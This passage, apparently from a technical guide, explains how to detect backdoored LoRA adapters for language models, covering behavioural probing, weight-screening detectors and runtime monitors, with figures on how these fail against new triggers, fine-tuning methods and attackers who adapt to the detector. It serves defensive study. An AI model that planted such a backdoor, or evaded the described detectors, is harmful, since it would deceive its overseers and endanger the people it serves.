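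A large probe set will also produce some suspicious results by chance. Suppose each probe is tested on 60 inputs, and a clean adapter has a one in 60 chance of getting each input wrong. Among 1,000 harmless probes, about 18 will show four or more errors. The tester should therefore repeat any suspicious probe on new inputs. If the effect persists, removing words from the probe one at a time will show which part causes it.

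The tester should run the same probes on the base model without the adapter and, for open-ended tasks, read the answers that differ most. This comparison has limits because the adapter is meant to change the answers.

The tester can get a better comparison by training reference adapters on checked data, using the same base model, rank and α as the candidate but different random seeds. If the reference adapters give similar outputs on a probe and the candidate's output differs, that probe is worth examining more closely.

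A few references aren't enough to set a reliable threshold. Suppose the tester flags any candidate that scores above all four of their references. If the candidate is also clean and was trained in a similar way, each of the five adapters is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in five. Lowering it to one in 20 takes 19 references. Training that many is practical for a small classifier like Lelle's, which needed only 200 training steps, but may not be for a large chatbot.

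If the adapter passes, the tester knows that these probes found no backdoor on these inputs. Tests on real traffic can also put an upper bound on the risk of accidental activation. If 3,000 randomly chosen messages produce no planted behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one such message in a thousand. This bound doesn't apply to messages from the attacker, who will include the trigger on purpose.

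The reassurance a pass gives also depends on how many backdoors the test catches. Suppose one adapter in a hundred has a backdoor, and the test catches 83% of such adapters without false alarms, as the Microsoft scanner did with the low-rank models. A pass then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.17%. This holds only if the adapter's backdoor is like the ones in the trial. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors with triggers scattered across a conversation, and one that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. An adapter that passed therefore needs another test if the user trains it further.

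## Screening the weights without running the model

Behavioural probing can miss a backdoor if no test input activates it. Weight screening instead looks for signs of tampering in the adapter's weights, without running the model, and needs no trigger, test prompts or training data. Some methods need very little computing. Lelle computed one useful statistic for a rank-16 adapter in under a second on an ordinary processor.

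Setup takes more work. Nobody can recognise a backdoor by reading millions of weights, so most methods learn to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones by training on hundreds of examples made for the purpose.

### Why an adapter is easier to screen than a whole model

Researchers first developed weight screening for whole models. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors (also called trojans), gave teams sets of clean and backdoored models and asked them to classify new ones. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one approach that tests whether comparing a weighted sum of a model's weights with a threshold can tell clean models from backdoored ones, in which case the two groups are linearly separable.

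*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a weighted sum of a model's weights can often reveal a backdoor. The detector used logistic regression on the 1,000 most informative weights. It worked better when the weights of the pre-trained model they shared were first subtracted from each fine-tuned model. For models that answer questions about a text, this raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. The subtraction leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, which are what an adapter file contains.

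Adapters for the same base model are also easy to compare because they all modify the same frozen weights. Networks trained from different random starts are harder to compare. Two of them may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so row 5 of one matrix need not correspond to row 5 of the other. On one set of small image classifiers trained this way, Huster and colleagues got an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting each matrix's weights by size raised it to 0.87.

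The comparison has to use the product BA, though, rather than A and B separately. Doubling every number in A and halving every number in B changes both matrices but leaves the update the same.

In whole models, the size of the weights was a poor guide to whether a model had a backdoor. Huster and colleagues compared the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored image classifiers, and the two groups overlapped almost completely, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A detector that used the norm of each weight matrix separately was right only 64% of the time.

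### PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues built PEFTGuard, a detector that works on the whole update instead of a few selected numbers. Building it takes three steps.

The first step is to train many adapters on random samples of a task's data, adding poisoned examples to half of the samples. The second step is to multiply out BA for the query and value matrices in every layer. BA has the same shape for a rank-8 adapter as for a rank-256 one, even though their A and B matrices have different shapes. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so each adapter becomes a stack of 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.

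The third step is to train a neural network to label each stack as clean or backdoored. Its first layer is convolutional, so it condenses the input patch by patch, using the same small set of weights each time. Fully connected layers then classify the condensed input. Without the convolution, each unit in the first fully connected layer would need a separate weight for each of the billion inputs.

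The convolution improves accuracy as well as saving memory. When Sun and colleagues averaged each patch instead, accuracy on one set of adapters fell from 98% to 50%, the same as guessing. Keeping the largest value in each patch gave 89%. Averaging lets positive and negative changes cancel, so the signs of tampering seem to be in the fine detail of the update.

### PADBench and the results on it

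The training examples come from PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters that Sun and colleagues created and released. Most are for language models, with a few sets for image models. The text tasks are judging film reviews, sorting news articles, answering questions about a passage, and following general instructions. The triggers are words, sentences, grammatical patterns and a writing style. 5% of the training data is poisoned. The adapters use LoRA and four variants, including QLoRA, DoRA and AdaLoRA.

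The table shows how often PEFTGuard was right about adapters for Llama 2 7B that it had not seen in training.

| Task | Word trigger | Sentence trigger | Grammar trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| News articles | 100% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Questions about a passage | not tested | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| General instructions | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

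Accuracy was also between 98% and 100% for each of the five PEFT methods and each of seven base models. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier for each setting and tested it on adapters made in the same way. These tests don't measure how well such a classifier does on unfamiliar adapters, which is a harder problem.

Earlier detectors did much worse. On film-review classifiers with a sentence trigger, T-Miner and AttenTD were right 50% of the time, PICCOLO 76% and MNTD 88%, compared with 98–99% for PEFTGuard. The test put the first two at a disadvantage, because T-Miner was designed for an older kind of network and AttenTD tries only single words as triggers. MNTD is more comparable to PEFTGuard because it also trains a classifier on example models, but it uses their responses to chosen queries instead of their weights. On adapters for general instructions, MNTD was right only 51% of the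 time, while PEFTGuard made no mistakes.

PEFTGuard works with fewer examples than PADBench provides. With 100 training adapters, and 40 more to check progress during training, it was right 97% of the time. With 200 training adapters, it reached 100%. A company that vets many adapters for one base model could produce that many, but training 140 adapters to check a single download would make little sense.

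In PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters, the backdoor worked only 11% of the time on average, yet PEFTGuard classified all the test adapters correctly. The classifier apparently detects traces of poisoned training, whether or not the training produced a reliable backdoor. This helps catch weak backdoors that probing might miss, but a flagged adapter may not do what the attacker wanted.

PEFTGuard normally examines only the query and value updates. Sun and colleagues got equally good results from other attention matrices, but they did not test feed-forward ones on language models. An attacker could put a backdoor entirely in the feed-forward matrices and merge it with a clean adapter that changes only the attention matrices. The query and value updates would be identical to the clean adapter's, so no classifier could find the backdoor in them. It is therefore important to check the configuration file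 to see which matrices an adapter changes, and to use a screening method that covers all of them.

### Five numbers for each matrix

A much smaller description of an adapter can also be enough. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise each update with five statistics. If the singular values of the update are σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ, from largest to smallest, the statistics are:

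- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²);
- the energy share, E = σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is the largest value's share of the total;
- the spectral entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is highest when all the singular values are equal;
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

The table works out the first four for three rank-4 updates.

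| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Energy share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 7.21 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The largest singular value and the norm measure the size of an update, so doubling the update doubles both. The energy share and entropy stay the same, because they measure how far the update is concentrated in one direction. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the directions in use, which is 4 for the first two updates and about 2.6 for the third. This count can't exceed the rank, so entropies are comparable only between adapters of the same rank.

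Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A matrix with 1,000 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, has a kurtosis of 1. A matrix of the same size with five entries of 10, five of −10 and the rest zero has the same Frobenius norm but a kurtosis of 100.

Finding the singular values of a 4096 × 4096 matrix takes a lot of computing, but the low rank allows a shortcut. Any matrix with at least as many rows as columns can be written as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is a small square matrix. Applying this to B and to the transpose of A gives

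B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ᵀ only rotates directions without stretching them, so the nonzero singular values of BA are those of R₁R₂ᵀ, an r × r matrix. At rank 16, this matrix has 256 entries, compared with 16.8 million in BA.

In the toy adapter from the first section, A is the row (0, 1) and B is the column (0, 4). At rank 1, R₁ is the length of B, which is 4, and R₂ is the length of A, which is 1. Their product, 4, is the singular value found earlier. The shortcut doesn't give the kurtosis, which depends on the individual entries of BA.

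Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute the five statistics for the query, key, value and output updates of one layer. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

### How well the five statistics work

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B). They trained the clean adapters on eight public datasets covering instructions, reasoning, questions, coding and classification. Half of the poisoned adapters had a rare token as the trigger, and half had an ordinary phrase. In both groups, 1% to 5% of the training data was poisoned. The detector then correctly classified all 300 adapters in a separate test set, which had 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each base model.

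This was a favourable test, because the poisoned test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the calibration set. They also had rank 16 and changed the attention matrices of only one layer, the 21st, so the backdoor had to fit into four updates. Most real adapters change every layer, which could leave a fainter trace in each. The choice of layer also mattered. On a combined measure of how easy the two groups were to tell apart, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored only 0.07.

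Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each statistic alone to see which were useful. The table gives the AUC for each, averaged over the four attention matrices. They counted a statistic as useful whether it was higher or lower in poisoned adapters, so even a useless one would score slightly above 0.5.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
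| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The shape of the update was much more informative than its size. But the best statistic and the most important attention matrices differed between base models, so the detector needs separate calibration for each model.

In the Llama adapters, the weights sometimes showed what the backdoor did. The poisoned adapters replied to the trigger with one planted word. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for that token. Comparing an update's strongest output direction with the same stored vectors gives a ranked list of the tokens that direction favours.

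Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for the planted word among the top 20 tokens and recorded its position, or 21 if it was missing. The average was 21 for clean adapters, so the word never appeared. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average was 20.4, and the word was still usually missing. The average fell to 9.6 with 3% poisoned and 4.8 with 5%.

This check needs no labelled adapters, and a person can judge its result. However, it works best when the planted reply is one that a clean adapter would not normally give. If a backdoor makes the email sorter answer "routine", finding "routine" near the top of the list is not evidence of a backdoor, because a clean sorter must also produce that word.

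### Why a backdoor might concentrate the update

The way training changes a matrix offers one explanation. For a single token, training changes a weight matrix roughly in proportion to ghᵀ, where h is the matrix's input vector and g is the direction in which its output should move. Such a change has rank 1. In poisoned examples, the trigger adds something similar to h every time, and the planted reply calls for a similar g. The changes therefore pile up along one direction. (LoRA trains A and B instead of W, but much the same reasoning applies.)

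Clean examples vary more than poisoned ones, so the weight changes they cause partly cancel. Similarly, 400 steps in unrelated directions end only about √400 = 20 steps from the start, which is less far than 25 steps of the same length in one direction. A few dozen poisoned examples can therefore change the weights as much as several hundred clean ones.

Lelle's results seem to contradict this. He compared 4 clean adapters for his prompt-injection filter with 30 poisoned ones. Most measures of concentration had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.64, close to guessing. The best statistic measured how much the sizes of an adapter's 196 updates varied. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of each update, adjusted it for the dimensions of the matrix, and took the standard deviation. This was higher in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one, including the poisoned adapters his probes missed.

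If the statistic were unrelated to poisoning, the chance of the four clean adapters having the four lowest values would be 1 in 46,376, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned one was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, a difference of only about 1%. The clean values differed from each other by almost 3%, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have scored higher than the lowest poisoned one.

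In Lelle's data, the spectral entropy of the feed-forward updates was lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.92. Lower entropy means more concentration, so Lelle goes too far in concluding that the data decisively reject the idea of a backdoor concentrated in a few directions.

The remaining disagreement may arise because the backdoors did different things. The adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had to produce a word unrelated to their task, which probably required a new output direction. Lelle's only had to give one of the filter's two normal answers where it was wrong, and could reuse a direction that the task had already strengthened. No one appears to have tested this explanation, so for now it is safer to measure both size and shape, in the feed-forward matrices as well as in attention.

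### A middle way

PEFTGuard uses a billion numbers for each adapter, and the five-statistic method uses 20. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses 49,152, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard. Attention in each layer of Llama 2 7B consists of 32 heads, which are parallel units that each use their own slice of the matrices. For each head, Z-PEFT computes 16 numbers from the singular values of its slice, including the eight largest values and several measures of concentration. It does this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, in all 32 layers.

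With 850 training adapters, PEFTGuard's input would have filled 3.3 terabytes of memory, so Pitzalis and colleagues had to keep reloading it from disk. They stopped training after 24 hours, when PEFTGuard had been through the data almost three times. Z-PEFT finished training in 31 minutes and the five-statistic method in a minute and a half. Checking the test adapters took 73 minutes with PEFTGuard, 14 minutes with Z-PEFT and 40 seconds with the five statistics.

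Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT on PADBench adapters of the kinds included in its training data and measured an AUC of 0.9986 and an accuracy of 97.9%. The accuracy is somewhat inflated because they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a real user wouldn't know.

No head, layer or matrix stood out in the detector's decisions, although the researchers had expected a backdoor to leave traces in particular heads. The detector may therefore work by combining weak evidence from the whole adapter. The most influential numbers were measures of concentration, kurtosis, entropy and effective rank, which fits the results for the five statistics better than it fits Lelle's.

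### Methods that need no labelled adapters

All these detectors need examples of backdoored adapters, and a new attack may not resemble those examples. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) avoids the need for examples by using the weights to decide what to monitor while the model runs. This means the model has to be run, but the user still doesn't have to know the trigger.

The method takes the change to two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP's down projection, which write their results directly into the token's vector. For each matrix, it finds the 20 output directions along which the change is strongest. A rank-16 adapter can change each matrix along at most 16 output directions, so the method covers everything that the update can write.

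As the model processes ordinary conversations, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's vector and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values. When a new input produces a value outside the recorded range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range. The trigger activates something the fine-tuning taught the model, so it should produce an unusually high or low value along at least one direction.

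The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more conversations. If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low along a given direction is 2/n. If the monitor tracks t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer, t is 1,280, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 conversations. In practice the rate should fall faster, because an unusual conversation often sets records along several directions at once.

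Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on five LoRA backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. For four of them, it flagged every triggered conversation by the time the model had finished its reply, with false alarms on 0.2–0.4% of ordinary conversations. For the fifth, it flagged only 67%, and 27% before the model began to reply. The paper's headline figure of 93–100% leaves this case out. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did worse here because the trigger was made of common words that also appeared in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the monitor's recorded range. When they repeated the test with different trigger words, the monitor did much better.

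The monitor works best if the traffic used to set the ranges doesn't contain the trigger. It can't monitor adapters that change only the query and value matrices, as most of those in PADBench do, unless it is extended to those matrices.

The same directions can help a user learn what a model was fine-tuned for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models and examined those with the most extreme values along each direction. Some directions in Qwen 2.5 7B responded to emojis. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. An adapter's undisclosed habits might show up in the same way, but a backdoor would show up only if one of the conversations happened to contain the trigger.

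LoRAScan, built by Obidov, Guo and colleagues, also needs no labelled adapters. While the model runs, it monitors the outputs of the A matrices in the 5% of places where they vary least on clean prompts, and rejects any input that causes an unusual spike there. In their tests it rejected 98.5% of triggered inputs. Obidov and colleagues point out that a detector like PEFTGuard classifies the adapter as a whole, so a false alarm can lead the user to discard a good adapter. A monitor rejects individual inputs and lets the user keep the adapter, but it has to run for as long as the adapter is in use.

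### Screening one adapter

A user with a single adapter to check will rarely find an existing detector calibrated for the same base model, rank and set of matrices. The clean reference adapters recommended for behavioural probing can also provide a baseline here. The user computes the size and shape statistics for every update in the candidate and the references, then looks for candidate values outside the references' range. The calculation should include the factor α/r.

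Listing the tokens that the strongest output directions favour can also help, at least for the attention output and down-projection matrices. If the list for an email-sorting adapter includes a company name or part of a computer command, that needs an explanation. Such a token may be the planted reply rather than the trigger, but the tester then knows what to look for in the model's answers.

An adapter still needs probing if its weight statistics are normal, and more thorough probing if they are unusual. Lelle combined the two methods by flagging an adapter if either its outlier_gap or the spread of its norms was too high. This flagged all 30 poisoned adapters and none of the 4 clean ones, even when none of the probes were related to the trigger. However, he set both thresholds on those same 34 adapters, so the result shows that each method can catch poisoned adapters that the other misses,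 but not how often the combination would be right about a new adapter.

If the publisher supplies only a merged model, the user first has to subtract the base weights. The difference won't have an exact low rank, because saving the merged weights at 16-bit precision rounds every entry, which adds a little noise in thousands of directions. The user should therefore compute the shape statistics from only the largest few singular values. To treat the reference adapters the same way, the user should merge each one into the base, save the result at the same precision and subtract the base again.

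## How far weight screening can be trusted

Weight screening gets near-perfect scores on adapters that researchers made in the same way as the detector's training examples. A downloaded adapter may carry a different kind of backdoor, or its publisher may have used a different fine-tuning method, rank or base model. The same detectors do worse in these cases, and sometimes no better than guessing.

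### New kinds of attack

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on news-sorting adapters with one type of trigger, then tested it on adapters with other types. The table gives its accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

| Trained on | Word | Sentence | Grammar | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% (1.00) | 50% (0.67) | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.66) |
| Sentence | 54% (0.85) | 98% (1.00) | 54% (0.89) | 64% (0.97) |
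| Grammar | 57% (0.83) | 61% (0.85) | 99% (1.00) | 95% (0.99) |
| Style | 50% (0.80) | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.85) | 100% (1.00) |

Half of the adapters were clean, so guessing would score 50%. PEFTGuard scored between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 tests on an unfamiliar trigger. It scored higher only when it was trained on the grammar attack and tested on the style attack, perhaps because both attacks rewrite the whole text instead of inserting something into it. But it scored 50% when it was trained on style and tested on grammar.

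The AUCs are much better than the accuracies because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a detector flags anything above 0.5, clean adapters score 0.01 to 0.05, and adapters from a new attack score 0.06 to 0.30. The AUC is 1.0 because every backdoored adapter scores higher than every clean one, but the detector flags nothing, so its accuracy is 50% on an equal mix of the two. A lower threshold would fix this, but the user would need many clean adapters to set it.

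Training a classifier on several attacks helps it detect unfamiliar ones. When Sun and colleagues trained on three types of trigger, accuracy on the fourth rose to 90–95%, but this also required two changes to the training. They added contrastive learning, which pushes the network to represent adapters with the same label in similar ways, and averaged the weights of three separately trained classifiers. With grammar as the unfamiliar trigger, accuracy was 68% with contrastive learning alone, 74% with averaging alone and 91% with both. When they trained on only two types of trigger, accuracy stayed between 50% and 59% even with both changes.

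Pitzalis and colleagues compared three detectors on the same news-sorting adapters. Over the 12 tests on an unfamiliar trigger, the average AUC was 0.87 for their Z-PEFT, 0.82 for PEFTGuard and 0.48 for the five spectral statistics. With three types of trigger in training, the averages were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.47. The second PEFTGuard figure is probably too low because its training was limited to 24 hours. Sun and colleagues' improved version of PEFTGuard averaged 0.96 on the same four unfamiliar triggers, so it isn't clear whether Z-PEFT or PEFTGuard handles new attacks better.

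The five statistics performed poorly even when training and testing used the same trigger, with an AUC of 0.45 for words, 0.41 for grammar and 0.64 for style, so unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain the result. However, Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version that reduces one layer to five numbers, while the detector that scored 100% computes five numbers for each of four attention matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that a more condensed summary would probably be less robust. The adapters also differed, since those in the re-test changed two attention matrices in every layer instead of four in a single layer. The re-test shows that the method can fail outside its original conditions but doesn't show which difference was responsible.

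Z-PEFT can also perform poorly on adapters unlike those it was trained on. On one set of backdoored adapters for general instructions, its AUC was 1.00 when its training set included similar adapters and 0.64 when it didn't, even though the training set still contained a different attack on closely related data.

### New fine-tuning methods

When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard only on plain LoRA adapters, its accuracy was at least 99% on QLoRA, DoRA and LoRA+ (which trains A and B at different learning rates). On AdaLoRA, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000.

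An AUC of zero means that every clean adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would have separated the two groups perfectly, but nobody could know to do that without labelled AdaLoRA adapters. Z-PEFT had a similar problem, with an AUC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters when it was trained without any.

Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank leaves a different pattern in the weights. After training on some AdaLoRA adapters, both detectors perfectly separated poisoned ones from clean ones, so poisoning does change their weights in a detectable way. A user should check which fine-tuning method is listed in the adapter's configuration file and ignore the score if the detector wasn't trained on adapters made with that method.

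### New base models and ranks

PEFTGuard needs a new classifier for any base model whose matrices have different dimensions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters for three base models and found that the base model affected the five spectral statistics more than poisoning did.

A threshold set on some adapters can work badly on others, as happened with Lelle's norm statistic, which measures how much the sizes of an adapter's updates vary from matrix to matrix. Lelle set the threshold at 1.052, the highest value among four clean rank-16 adapters for Qwen 1.5B. The table gives the values in units of 10⁻⁴ and the number of adapters above that threshold.

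| Model and rank | Clean range | Poisoned range | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 | 0.573–0.642 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 19 | 0.65 |

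At rank 8 the threshold caught no poisoned adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean one. Lelle replies that the configuration file states the rank, so a user can calibrate a threshold for each rank. The results support this, because at both ranks the three poisoned adapters scored above the three clean ones. A useless statistic would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing that order at one rank and a 1 in 400 chance of producing it at both.

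Recalibrating requires many training runs, because each combination of base model and rank needs its own clean adapters. Covering three models at three ranks, with 19 reference adapters per combination to keep false alarms to about one in 20, means training 171 adapters. Even then, the references may not match the candidate's learning rate or number of training steps, since the configuration file states the rank and α but normally not those two settings. A difference in either could easily shift the statistic by more than 2%, which was the gap between the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one at rank 8.

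Recalibrating didn't help with Qwen 7B. Lelle had four clean adapters for that model, and 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean one. The best of his 19 weight statistics had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The main cause of the overlap was the random seed. Among adapters with the same seed, the norm statistic varied by at most 0.027, whatever the amount of poisoned data. Changing the seed while keeping the amount the same moved it by up to 0.064. With more clean adapters, one could measure this noise better but not reduce it.

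On Llama 1B, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but four others, including the average size of the updates, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weaker evidence than the results at ranks 8 and 32, because Lelle identified those four after seeing the data. With three adapters in each group, a useless statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other, so about two out of 19 useless statistics would do so by chance.

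Rank is less of a problem for detectors that learn from many numbers at once. PEFTGuard, trained at rank 256, was at least 96% accurate at eight other ranks from 8 to 2048. Z-PEFT's AUC was at least 0.96 at each rank left out of its training set. No weight detector has been shown to work this well on an unfamiliar base model, whereas Lelle's behavioural detector worked on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B with its original threshold.

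### Matrices the detector does not read

The language-model tests of PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the five-statistic method covered only attention updates. If an adapter also changes the feed-forward matrices, a backdoor may act mostly outside the attention updates.

Lelle tested this with activation patching, using one clean adapter for his injection filter and one with a backdoor. He ran both on 30 injections that contained the trigger, and the backdoored adapter let 22 through. He then recorded the outputs of one type of matrix in the clean run and used them to replace the corresponding outputs in the backdoored run, four neighbouring layers at a time. If the backdoor depends on those outputs, replacing them should stop it.

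| Outputs replaced | Fewest injections let through | Average over all positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 30 | 73% |
| Value | 14 of 30 | 61% |
| Gate (feed-forward) | 3 of 30 | 37% |
| Down-projection (feed-forward) | 1 of 30 | 28% |

Replacing the down-projection's outputs in layers 18 to 21 had the strongest effect and almost disabled the backdoor. Yet poisoning had enlarged the gate updates most, by an average of 2.9%, compared with 1.9% for the down-projection updates and 0.4% for the value updates. The matrix that changes most is therefore not necessarily the one whose output matters most to the backdoor.

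Lelle's conclusion that the value matrices play no causal part is slightly too strong, because replacing their outputs cut the successes from 22 to 14 at one position. The down-projection result can't be attributed to that matrix alone. Everything the feed-forward part computes leaves through it, so replacing its output also removes the effect of any changes to the gate and up matrices. The experiment suggests that the feed-forward part as a whole is involved, but it covered only one pair of adapters and didn't test the query, key, output or up matrices.

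A backdoor can work without any change to the feed-forward layers. PADBench's film-review adapters for Llama 2 7B change only the query and value matrices, and their backdoors worked at least 94% of the time. Backdoors apparently form in whichever matrices are trained. Screening should therefore cover every matrix the adapter changes, including any in the weight file that the configuration file doesn't list.

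### Differences other than the backdoor

A detector can score 100% without detecting backdoors if the clean and poisoned adapters in its test also differ in some other way. For example, if all the clean adapters came from long training runs and all the poisoned ones from short runs, the detector could learn to recognise short runs.

Lelle's statistic, like PEFTGuard, responds to something besides a working backdoor. He trained one adapter each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. None had a working backdoor, but all three had a norm statistic above 1.052, the maximum for clean adapters. The adapter with 5 poisoned examples scored 1.101, higher than the average of 1.085 for adapters with 20, in which the backdoor usually worked.

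One possible explanation is that poisoned data is harder to fit. It contains pairs of nearly identical messages with opposite labels, and separating them may take larger updates. In that case, an honest publisher's adapter could also get a high score if its training data was carelessly labelled. Lelle did not test this by training adapters on the same number of mislabelled examples with no shared trigger.

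In their test of the five statistics, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe the clean adapters by dataset but the poisoned ones only by trigger and share of poisoned data. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower range of tasks, the tasks could explain part of the difference in the weights. The poisoned adapters were also trained to give one fixed reply, so the detector may be specific to such replies and miss a backdoor that reverses a label or slants an answer.

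PADBench's clean and poisoned adapters are better matched in this respect, because those for the same task were trained on random samples of the same dataset. But the backdoors in its instruction-following adapters produce toxic text. A detector could succeed on these adapters by recognising that they had learned to write toxic text, and might then flag a clean adapter trained to write crime fiction.

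The tests on new attacks also provide little evidence about false alarms. For the news and film-review tasks, PADBench pairs the same pool of clean adapters with every type of attack, so only the poisoned adapters were really unfamiliar to the detector. Clean adapters on a public hub vary far more, because thousands of people trained them for different purposes with different settings.

A user can test with little effort whether a detector raises too many false alarms on a base model by running it on a hundred or so popular adapters for that model, from many publishers. Some of the adapters may not be clean, but if the detector flags 30, most of those are probably false alarms and the detector is of little use on that model.

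### Attackers who know the detector

Sun and colleagues also tested PEFTGuard against attackers who prepared their adapters to evade it. Evasion usually weakened the backdoor, but in intermediate cases the adapters often passed while keeping much of the backdoor's effect and nearly all of their accuracy on the stated task. Li and colleagues report that PEFTGuard was ineffective against one later attack. Neither the five-statistic method nor Z-PEFT has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. A normal score is therefore weaker evidence that an adapter is safe when a skilled attacker would want to subvert its work.

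### What an alarm is worth

A small test can't rule out a high false-alarm rate, even if it produces no false alarms. For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters and flagged none. If the true false-alarm rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 6%, so the test is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. By the same reasoning, a detector that catches all 50 poisoned adapters in a test could still miss up to about 6% of poisoned adapters in general. For a test with only four clean adapters, as in Lelle's main experiment, the limit would be 53%, and even that is too low, because he used the same four to set the threshold.

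A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 10 are backdoored, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored adapters with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Only about 9 of the hub's roughly 1,000 alarms would be correct, or less than 1%. If the false-alarm rate were 6%, the hub would get about 6,000 false alarms.

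The same alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. If the publisher's history suggests a 1% chance of a backdoor, an alarm from this detector raises it to about 49%. Provenance checks therefore affect how seriously to take a score.

Catching 95% with 1% false alarms is also optimistic for an unfamiliar attack. Z-PEFT's AUC averaged 0.94 after training on three attacks and 0.87 after training on one. An AUC doesn't determine the catch rate at a given false-alarm rate, but it can be used to estimate that rate roughly if the scores of clean and backdoored adapters are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUC of 0.94 would then catch about 46% of backdoored adapters, and one with an AUC of 0.87 would catch about 24%.

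Even so, a detector like the one in the example could help a hub decide which adapters to test. Giving every adapter an hour of behavioural tests would take 100,000 hours, while testing only the flagged ones would take about 1,000. The flagged adapters would include 9 or 10 of the 10 backdoored ones, though the tests might not expose every backdoor. This kind of triage doesn't need a perfect threshold, because the hub can test the highest-scoring adapters first and work down for as long as it has time.

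A hub shouldn't remove an adapter or accuse its publisher based on the score alone, since nearly all the flagged publishers in this example are innocent. A company vetting a single adapter can treat a high score as a reason to ask the publisher about the training data. A low score is only mildly reassuring, even from a detector calibrated for the same base model, method and matrices.

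## Comparing the adapted model's internals with the base model's

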